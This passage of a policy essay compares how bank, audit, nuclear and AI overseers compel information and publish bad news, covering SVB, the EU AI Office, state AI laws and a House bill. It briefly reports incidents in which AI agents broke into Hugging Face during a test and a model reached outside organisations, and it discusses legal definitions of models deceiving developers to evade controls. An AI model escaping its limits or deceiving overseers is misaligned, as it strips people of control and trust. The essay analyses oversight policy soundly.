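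Parliament is not bound by section 348, so the FCA sent the committee the report and the committee published it on 20 February. Nicky Morgan, who chaired the committee, called the findings "disgraceful", according to Mondo Visione's *United Kingdom Parliament Treasury Committee Update* (2018). She said the unit had put income for RBS ahead of its customers' health, through made-up fees and high interest rates. She also cited an earlier leak of the report as a reason to publish an authentic copy. The FCA had used a compulsory power to get the report, yet it had less freedom to publish than METR has at Anthropic.

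### Why examination reports are secret

American regulators call ratings, examination reports and related letters "confidential supervisory information". The Fed treats this material as its own property even when it is in a bank's files. Examiners who disclose it risk fines or jail, according to the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold it from people who request it. Unlike Exemption 4, Exemption 8 covers an agency's own conclusions, so the public can't obtain even the rating that examiners gave a bank.

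Examiners' reports are kept secret mainly because publishing them could start a run. A bank lends or invests most of its deposits, so it can't repay all its customers at once. If customers hear that examiners doubt a bank, those who withdraw first get their money back in full, and even a customer who thinks the bank is sound has reason to join them. Publishing an adverse finding can therefore make the bank fail. This problem doesn't arise with drugs, since publishing the results of a failed trial doesn't make a drug more toxic. It arises in a narrower form with AI, because publishing a working jailbreak makes a model more dangerous until the developer fixes it.

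Regulators also argue that bankers are franker in private. Frankness helps even an examiner who can question bankers under oath, because she still has to know what to ask. A banker who volunteers a worry about a loan saves her from having to find it.

The Fed tested the argument about runs in May 2009, during a banking crisis, when it published stress-test results for 19 large banking companies by name. It told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, and no run followed. This is good evidence that a regulator can safely publish bad news about banks, but the government had promised to supply the capital if private investors would not. Publishing would be riskier without such a promise.

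Secrecy also has exceptions. Regulators must normally publish formal enforcement orders but keep informal ones private, so an official can avoid publicity by choosing an informal order. Section 481 lets the Comptroller publish the examination report of a national bank that has not carried out his recommendations within 120 days, after giving it 90 days' notice. Comptrollers seem to have used this power rarely, if ever. A bank that expected publication would have a strong incentive to comply, but if it didn't, the Comptroller would have to either publish the report and risk a run on the bank or back down.

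Because bank examiners' reports are secret, outsiders can't check the examiners' work. If a bank looks healthy, its customers can't tell whether the examiners found no problems, missed one, or found a serious one and didn't act on it. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners missed some problems and didn't act on other serious ones they had found.

### Silicon Valley Bank before March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw money. Most of SVB's deposits were above the FDIC's insurance limit of $250,000, so depositors could lose money if the bank failed.

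On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

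The Fed was SVB's main federal supervisor, through its regional bank in San Francisco. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's later review, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A finding is a written demand that a bank fix a problem. Twelve of the 31 were "matters requiring immediate attention", the more urgent kind. One of these, about weaknesses in the bank's computer systems, had been open since June 2020.

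The examiners were less perceptive than the number 31 suggests. About half the findings in the Federal Reserve's published list concern computer security, data or suppliers. Six concern liquidity, a bank's ability to meet withdrawals. Only one concerns interest-rate risk, the main cause of SVB's losses, and the examiners didn't classify it as urgent. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they had noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed that risk but had only given advice.

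| Date | What the Fed's supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated SVB's liquidity "strong", the top grade |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent |
| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| August 2022 | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017, but still rated its liquidity "satisfactory" |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on SVB's unreliable interest-rate models |
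| March 2023 | Had not yet delivered an enforcement agreement after more than seven months' work |

From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. This broke a Fed regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". SVB's managers then switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid some of the risk.

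The ratings also lagged behind the examiners' own letters. In March 2019 the examiners told SVB that "significant efforts are still needed" on risk management, but they rated its management satisfactory for 2018, 2019 and 2020 (Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*). On 14 February 2023, less than four weeks before the bank failed, Fed staff briefed the Fed's governors on the effects of rising interest rates and specifically mentioned SVB (Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*).

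The undelivered agreement was a memorandum of understanding, the same kind of document that the US institute signs with AI developers. Bank regulators use these memorandums as informal enforcement actions, and can follow them with a formal order if the bank does too little. Because the agreement was informal, the public would probably not have seen it even if the Fed had delivered it on time.

### What the public knew

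Investors could see much of the danger in SVB's accounts. At the end of 2022, the securities that SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, while shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. The accounts also showed that SVB relied heavily on uninsured deposits. A few analysts and journalists pointed this out, but most customers stayed until March 2023.

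Outsiders could not see the examiners' judgement that SVB's risk management was "not effective", the downgrade of August 2022 or the failed stress tests. SVB could not legally have published the examiners' judgements, even to reassure customers by describing how it was fixing the problems.

The secrecy also affected the Fed itself. SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. According to the ABA Banking Journal, published by the American Bankers Association, Fed officials left him there partly because removing him might have revealed confidential information and signalled that SVB was in trouble. He had no formal role in supervising SVB, but the arrangement looked bad, and officials feared that ending it could start a run.

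Earlier publication might not have saved SVB. If the Fed had announced the downgrade in August 2022, customers might have run then, when the securities had already lost much of their value. Publishing the first warnings about management in 2019 would have been safer, since SVB was smaller and rates were low. It might also have pushed the board to act on supervisors' findings, which directors treated largely as a compliance exercise.

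### The Fed's review of itself

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review on 28 April, seven weeks after SVB failed. It found that SVB's managers had failed to control their risks, and that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was or made it fix the problems they did find. It also blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision since 2018.

The Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents with its review of SVB's failure. The list on its website includes SVB's examination reports for 2016 to 2020 and a supervisory letter from November 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says it released them because the failure was exceptional. It also says that the review was written by Fed staff who had not supervised SVB, and that they had full access to internal messages and could interview colleagues. These staff were still reviewing their own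 employer, but the documents let outsiders check much of what they wrote.

Some of the most revealing disclosures were about the supervisors. Officials in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "strong" or "effective" every year from 2018 to 2022, and praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising SVB. Staff told the review they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, supervisors told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement on its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

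The Fed's independent inspector general also found that examiners had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but had not downgraded it until August 2022 (Federal Reserve OIG, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023). One of the inspector general's recommendations was that examiners look at future risks as well as current financial results.

A critic of the Fed told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners already had considerable tools but had used them on the wrong things. He thought supervision had come to resemble management consulting and needed to concentrate on the financial risks that can make a bank fail. The list of findings supports his view, since about 15 items concern technology and suppliers and only one concerns interest rates. But the liquidity findings were about the right subject, and the Fed didn't press those hard enough either.

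The Fed has since moved in the critic's direction. In late 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told examiners to prioritise material financial risks over weaknesses in procedures and paperwork. The Fed also planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30 per cent. In October 2025 the Comptroller and the FDIC proposed limiting findings mainly to practices likely to cause material financial harm. Examiners who followed the new approach at SVB might have spent less time on passwords and more on bonds. They might also have waited even longer for proof of harm, a habit the 2023 review had criticised. These changes do not affect what examiners may demand or publish, and the examination power in section 481 was still in force in July 2026.

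### Examiners who get too close

SVB could not deny examiners access, so the examiners' slowness must have had other causes. One possibility is regulatory capture, in which officials come to share the outlook of the firms they regulate.

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly New York Fed employees. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred to banks, avoided contradicting their bosses and softened their conclusions until everyone could agree on them. One employee told him that regulatory capture had become visible within weeks of examiners arriving at a bank. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up.

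Beim interviewed staff but did not compare examination files, so his report shows that staff believed capture was common, but not how often it changed a finding. Still, these were insiders criticising their own employer, and the Fed found the same pursuit of consensus in its supervision of SVB 14 years later. The New York Fed did not publish Beim's report, but the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis later released it.

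Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as part of a drive to recruit specialists, and it assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change the finding and dismissed her in May 2012 when she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in September 2014. In them, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the examiners were gentle when they raised it with Goldman.

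The New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and that it bases personnel decisions on performance. Dudley defended its work before a Senate subcommittee that November. Goldman maintained that it did have a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge had dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in April 2014 without deciding whose account was right, ruling that the Fed guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation that the whistleblower statute covered.

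A supervisor can have good reasons to overrule an examiner seven months into the job, and disagreement about what counts as a policy does not prove regulatory capture. But the examination papers were confidential, so outsiders could not check Segarra's finding against the evidence for it. They had only her account, the Fed's account and the secret recordings.

The prospect of a job at a bank is a more concrete temptation. Under a narrow rule in section 1820, a senior examiner who goes to work within a year for a bank she recently examined can be fined up to $250,000 and barred from the industry for up to five years. In 2014 Goldman hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, to advise banks. He obtained confidential Fed documents from a former colleague, and both later pleaded guilty. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's regulator and $36.3 million to the Fed.

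### The audit regulator's delayed publication

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, publishes some of its criticisms immediately and withholds the rest. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. A firm must cooperate or risk losing the registration it needs to audit listed companies.

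The public part of an inspection report describes audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. It names the audit firm but not the company audited. The private part covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, such as poor supervision or training. If the firm fixes them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, the criticism stays private permanently. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish it.

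The threat of publication gives a firm a reason to fix its procedures, while the public still learns about the bad audits. But the PCAOB can take years to publish its criticisms of those procedures. It first published quality-control criticisms of one of the four largest firms in October 2011, when it released the private part of a May 2008 report on Deloitte. And if a firm fixes a problem in time, readers can't tell how serious it was or whether the PCAOB was too easily satisfied.

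Secrecy also made the PCAOB's inspection plans worth stealing. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB staff helped people at the audit firm KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

An AI regulator could copy the split by publishing test results for a released model immediately, but giving the developer time to fix its internal safety procedures before publishing criticism of them. Twelve months would be too long. An audit firm may use much the same methods from year to year, but a frontier developer could replace its best model several times before the public learned that its safety procedures had been poor.

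In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted, as part of a large budget bill, to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in such a bill, and Congress dropped it. The PCAOB's chair left that July, and the SEC chose a new chair and board in January 2026. Congress did not change the 12-month rule, but the board decides whether a firm has fixed its problems, so a more lenient board could keep more criticism private.

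## Laws that compel AI developers to give information

For about a year, the US government could order frontier developers to report the results of their safety tests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created this reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industrial production for national defence. The Act also lets officials demand information from companies, and wilful refusal is a crime.

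The order applied to companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was probably more than any model had used at the time. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour. The department was about to start collecting the reports in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so officials would have struggled to compare results between developers.

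The White House said that month that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but never finished it. None of the companies' answers seems to have become public, so outsiders probably don't know whether any developer reported an alarming result. Under the Act, an official who discloses confidential answers can go to prison, unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

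President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do this without Congress because the duty rested on an order and not on a statute written for AI. The duty had covered only tests that developers chose to run, so a developer that looked for few dangers would have had little to report. It also gave officials no power to test a model themselves.

### The European Union's powers

In July 2026 Britain's AI minister told MPs that no country outside the United States had obtained pre-deployment access through statute. The next month the European Union gained a power that comes close. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Developers' duties under the EU's AI Act had already applied for a year, but the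 AI Office could not enforce them until then.

Every developer covered by these rules must keep technical documentation of its models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Four articles let the Commission check whether developers comply.

*Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online edition) lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must give its reasons, set a deadline, and warn the company about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

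*Article 92*, in the same European Commission edition, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Developers can release a model without waiting for an evaluation, whereas medicines need approval before they are sold.

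*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the European Commission can ask for when it evaluates a model, including the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers asked. METR had to negotiate for its employee-like access at Anthropic, and no American or British institute is known to have a legal right to any of this.

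The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they have had in at least the previous 12 months with any developer, not only the one under review. That could complicate appointing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire, which all agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI. The rule does not bar them automatically, and the Commission would have few qualified experts left if it did. The developer may object to an expert but does not choose one, whereas British financial regulators usually let the firm under review appoint its own.

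*Article 93*, also in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission "request" a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market temporarily, before it has opened formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

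*Article 101*, as the European Commission publishes it, lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores a request, so the word "request" is misleading. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing documents, giving misleading answers, denying access to a model and failing to carry out a measure. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for withholding information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives one of 1 per cent. No individual risks prison under these articles, whereas a bank executive who obstructs American examiners does.

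Articles 91 to 93 do not mention entering offices or questioning employees. The AI Office could examine a model as closely as the engineers who built it, but under these articles it could not summon an engineer to ask, for example, who had overruled a warning. It could ask the company in writing, and the company would decide who wrote the answer.

### Whether the Commission may publish bad news

The AI Act neither requires nor forbids the Commission to publish an evaluation. *Article 78*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, obliges everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Under the same article, this duty does not affect the authorities' rights and obligations regarding "the dissemination of warnings". So the Commission could probably announce that a named model had failed an evaluation, as long as it left out the developer's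 confidential information.

The developer could object to disclosure but not veto it. The implementing regulation sets out a procedure for documents that the Commission gathers after opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can make the developer justify each claim of confidentiality. If it decides that a passage is not secret, or that there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure", it gives the developer a week to object. It can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision and release the passage at least a week later. The developer could challenge that decision in the EU's courts, though the case might take much longer.

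This procedure does not formally cover evaluations that the AI Office carries out before opening proceedings. For those, the Commission has only the general wording of Article 78 as guidance. Members of the public could request the results under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release.

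The Commission thus has roughly the same freedom as American nuclear regulators to publish over a company's objection, but it lacks their practice of routinely publishing every ordinary inspection report. Articles 91 to 93 do not prevent it from keeping all its evaluations private.

### The first requests

The AI Office started using its powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions.

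Some of the questions concern the voluntary arrangements that American and British reviewers depend on. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked what access companies give to outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. A developer could be fined 3 per cent of its turnover for giving the Commission a misleading answer about METR, whereas it may lose some goodwill if it misleads METR itself.

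Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, notes that each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a "simple request" misleadingly but not for ignoring it. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception, so a developer that ignored its letter would be taking a considerable risk.

In October the Commission disclosed that it had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies volunteered and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. A reviewer without compulsory powers could only have relied on those documents or asked the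 companies to volunteer more.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, both report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. But the Act also tells developers of the most capable models to manage risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. A break-in at a real company does not seem like laboratory work, though the drafters were probably thinking of planned field trials, not escapes. If the companies are right that the exemption applies, the EU's powers are weakest before a model's release, when METR and Apollo Research think outside scrutiny matters most.

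Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU. So far, though, the Commission does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92, and therefore has had no adverse evaluation to publish or withhold. Nor does it appear to have ordered a measure under Article 93 or fined anyone.

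Staffing may be one reason for the slow start. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He thinks the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its powers is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened a case against the social network X within months but took about two more years to fine the company, in December 2025, which is a long time in the life of a frontier model.

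### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three laws require companies to publish and report information, but none gives state officials the power to test a model.

California's law, the template for others, requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why.

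Some information goes only to officials. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these reports through California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

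SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in met none of these conditions, since nobody was hurt. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by policy researchers, calls SB 53 a critical first step but warns that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

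New York gives developers much less time, requiring them to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for later violations can reach $3 million. The state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, runs the scheme and has already opened registration. The final text of New York's law otherwise follows California's closely.

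SB 53 bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from misdescribing how well they follow their own frameworks. Each violation can be fined up to $1 million, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. The maximum fine is well above the $120,000 that FirstEnergy paid for misleading the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but far below the value of launching a leading model a month early. The attorney general also has to find out that a statement was false, and neither California nor New York requires an independent audit that might reveal it.

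Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audits will be annual and start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Until then, officials in all three states will mostly depend on what developers write about themselves and on employees who contradict them. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Because a published framework won't show that a manager ignored it, this protection may be the law's most useful provision for uncovering bad news.

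Ziosi describes California officials as trusting companies to manage risks and then verifying their claims. The law does much more to support that trust than to help officials verify the claims. It still changes the position of a voluntary evaluator, because a state attorney general can now prosecute a developer over a flattering summary it publishes of METR's work.

### The House bill

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would go much further. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate proposal. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

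| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit, plus an assessment at least every six months |

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see records and systems and speak to staff. Because the audit tests the developer against its own framework, a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

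The six-monthly assessment addresses that weakness. A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the developer's safeguards are *adequate*, including for models used only internally. It would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before officials saw it. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

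The developer would then publish the assessment within 30 days, but could redact trade secrets, security information and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category is worrying because most adverse findings about a model's safeguards concern those mechanisms. A company could admit that it had removed two pages about its misuse filters without saying whether the filters worked. As a check, the bill would let federal or state attorneys general ask the department to review a redaction that seems too broad, and an official could read the full text to decide.

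The bill exempts the full assessment from the Freedom of Information Act, so it would not be available to the public, but officials could always see it. The bill is unclear about whether officials would see the full annual audit, because one clause gives them the redacted report and another requires developers to send them an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

The bill gives officials no power to test a model themselves. They could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident, but the licensed organisation would carry it out. Britain's financial regulators use outside experts similarly. The system might work well if wanting to be hired again did not make the licensed organisations too lenient. The department could revoke the licence of any that approved inadequate safeguards, which gives them a reason to be strict.

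A developer that knowingly misled the public in its report on a new model could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. If a false statement stood for months, a large company could face a much larger fine than under California's law, though probably still a smaller one than the EU's 3 per cent. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours. "Loss of control" of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would be much harder to leave out.

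The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the release, development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk:

- A provisional order could take effect at once and would last at most 45 days. It could lapse sooner if the developer asked for a hearing, where the department would have to show its evidence.
- A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. It would need written findings, and the department would have to publish it, with redactions.
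- Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilfully breaking one could mean up to ten years in prison.

This would also be the *only* way for the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 came with no public findings or hearing. Under the bill, Anthropic could have challenged such a letter in court as unauthorised. The government might reply that it had acted on ordinary national-security grounds rather than because of catastrophic risk, so the bill might not prevent every such letter.

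Another clause would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports. The three state laws impose such obligations, although a state could argue that a law already in force is not new. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the sponsors had narrowed this part after critics objected to an earlier version.

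The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. A rival Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026).

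### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's confidential proposal for a bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress but which had not been introduced. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

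The critics have a good point that without licences, nobody can disqualify an evaluator that approves everything, and developers would have a strong incentive to hire it. The case against going to court first is weaker. In June, a judge would have asked the government for its unpublished evidence against Anthropic's models. Courts can also act within hours when they have to. But a judge would expect proof, and officials who can't compel access to a model may not have any until the harm has happened.

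### Entering a developer's premises

A federal law that sent inspectors into developers' offices would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), which began when a workplace-safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho in 1975. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with him, even though Congress had authorised such inspections.

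But the Court made the warrant easy to get. An inspector can get one without suspecting a violation by showing a judge that the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting every firm of a certain size once a year. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the business, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

Some industries don't get this protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because vehicle dismantling was a "closely regulated" business, whose owners can expect inspections. It set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit the inspectors' discretion so that owners know who may search what,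 and when.

Frontier developers would probably not count as closely regulated today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to the category, although hotels need licences and follow many rules. It said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. AI developers face fewer rules than hotels do. But Congress might be able to change this by passing a detailed safety law. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court reasoned that a new industry such as nuclear power could qualify despite its short history of regulation.

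Using private inspectors might not avoid the legal limits on government searches. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had required or encouraged them. A developer could make the same argument about inspections by a licensed verification organisation. The House bill reduces this risk by relying on penalties that the government must seek in court, so a developer that refused an inspection would get a hearing before it had to pay.

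The Fourth Amendment is a much smaller obstacle to demands for documents. An agency can issue a subpoena without a warrant if Congress has authorised the inquiry and the request is relevant and not too broad, and the company can contest it before a judge. An order to let officials test a model over the internet looks more like a subpoena than a physical search, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question. Resident inspectors would be harder to arrange, because a warrant normally covers a particular inspection and not a permanent presence. Nuclear plant operators consent to resident inspectors when they take a licence. Congress would need another way to get AI developers' consent, or would have to persuade the courts to treat AI like mines and junkyards, which courts have allowed officials to inspect without a warrant.

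## How dependence on access affects what reviewers publish

Bank examiners can question a banker under oath but must keep the answers secret. The UK institute has no power to compel disclosure, yet it has named models from two of its most important partners in an embarrassing report. The table compares these reviewers with six others.

| Reviewer | Who starts a review | What it can demand | What follows refusal or lies | Who controls publication | Bad news in practice |
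|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | It asks and the developer agrees; it picks public models itself | Nothing | No penalty for refusing; lying may be a crime | The institute, within secrecy laws, unpublished agreements and White House instructions | Jailbreak results for one partner in 2024; since then, full reports only on Chinese models |
| UK institute | It asks and the developer agrees; it picks public models itself | Nothing | No penalty; ministers don't name companies that refuse | The institute, on unpublished terms | One incident report naming two partners' models; most flaws go privately to developers |
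| Agencies under the 2026 executive order | The developer | Nothing | No stated penalty, but an official has pointed to export controls | The government | No published assessments |
| METR and other embedded evaluators | The developer, by invitation | Only what it has agreed with the developer | No legal penalty; some evaluators may report refusals | The evaluator writes the conclusions; the developer can redact | Several adverse conclusions, one of them without most of the key evidence |
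| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The regulator | Records, entry, sworn answers | Fines, prosecution, shutdown | The regulator | Routine reports on named plants, except on security |
| Food and Drug Administration | The company applies; the regulator inspects factories | Full study reports, factory records | No approval; prosecution | The regulator; until 2025, usually the company for rejections | Public inspection findings; irregular release of rejection letters |
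| US bank examiners | The regulator, on a legal timetable | Almost any record, sworn answers | Fines, prison, loss of the right to do business | Statute and the regulators | Secret reports, with rare exceptions after a failure |
| EU AI Office | The regulator | Documents, weights, source code, tests | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | No evaluation that the public knows of |

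Reviewers that work by consent usually wait for a developer to give them access, while most of the others choose their own targets or follow a timetable. None of the first four can demand anything by law, though an agreement can give them extensive access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and read internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. A developer can normally refuse these arrangements without consequence, but the executive order's process is harder to classify because companies have reason to fear what might follow a refusal. Control over publication does not depend on a reviewer's legal powers.

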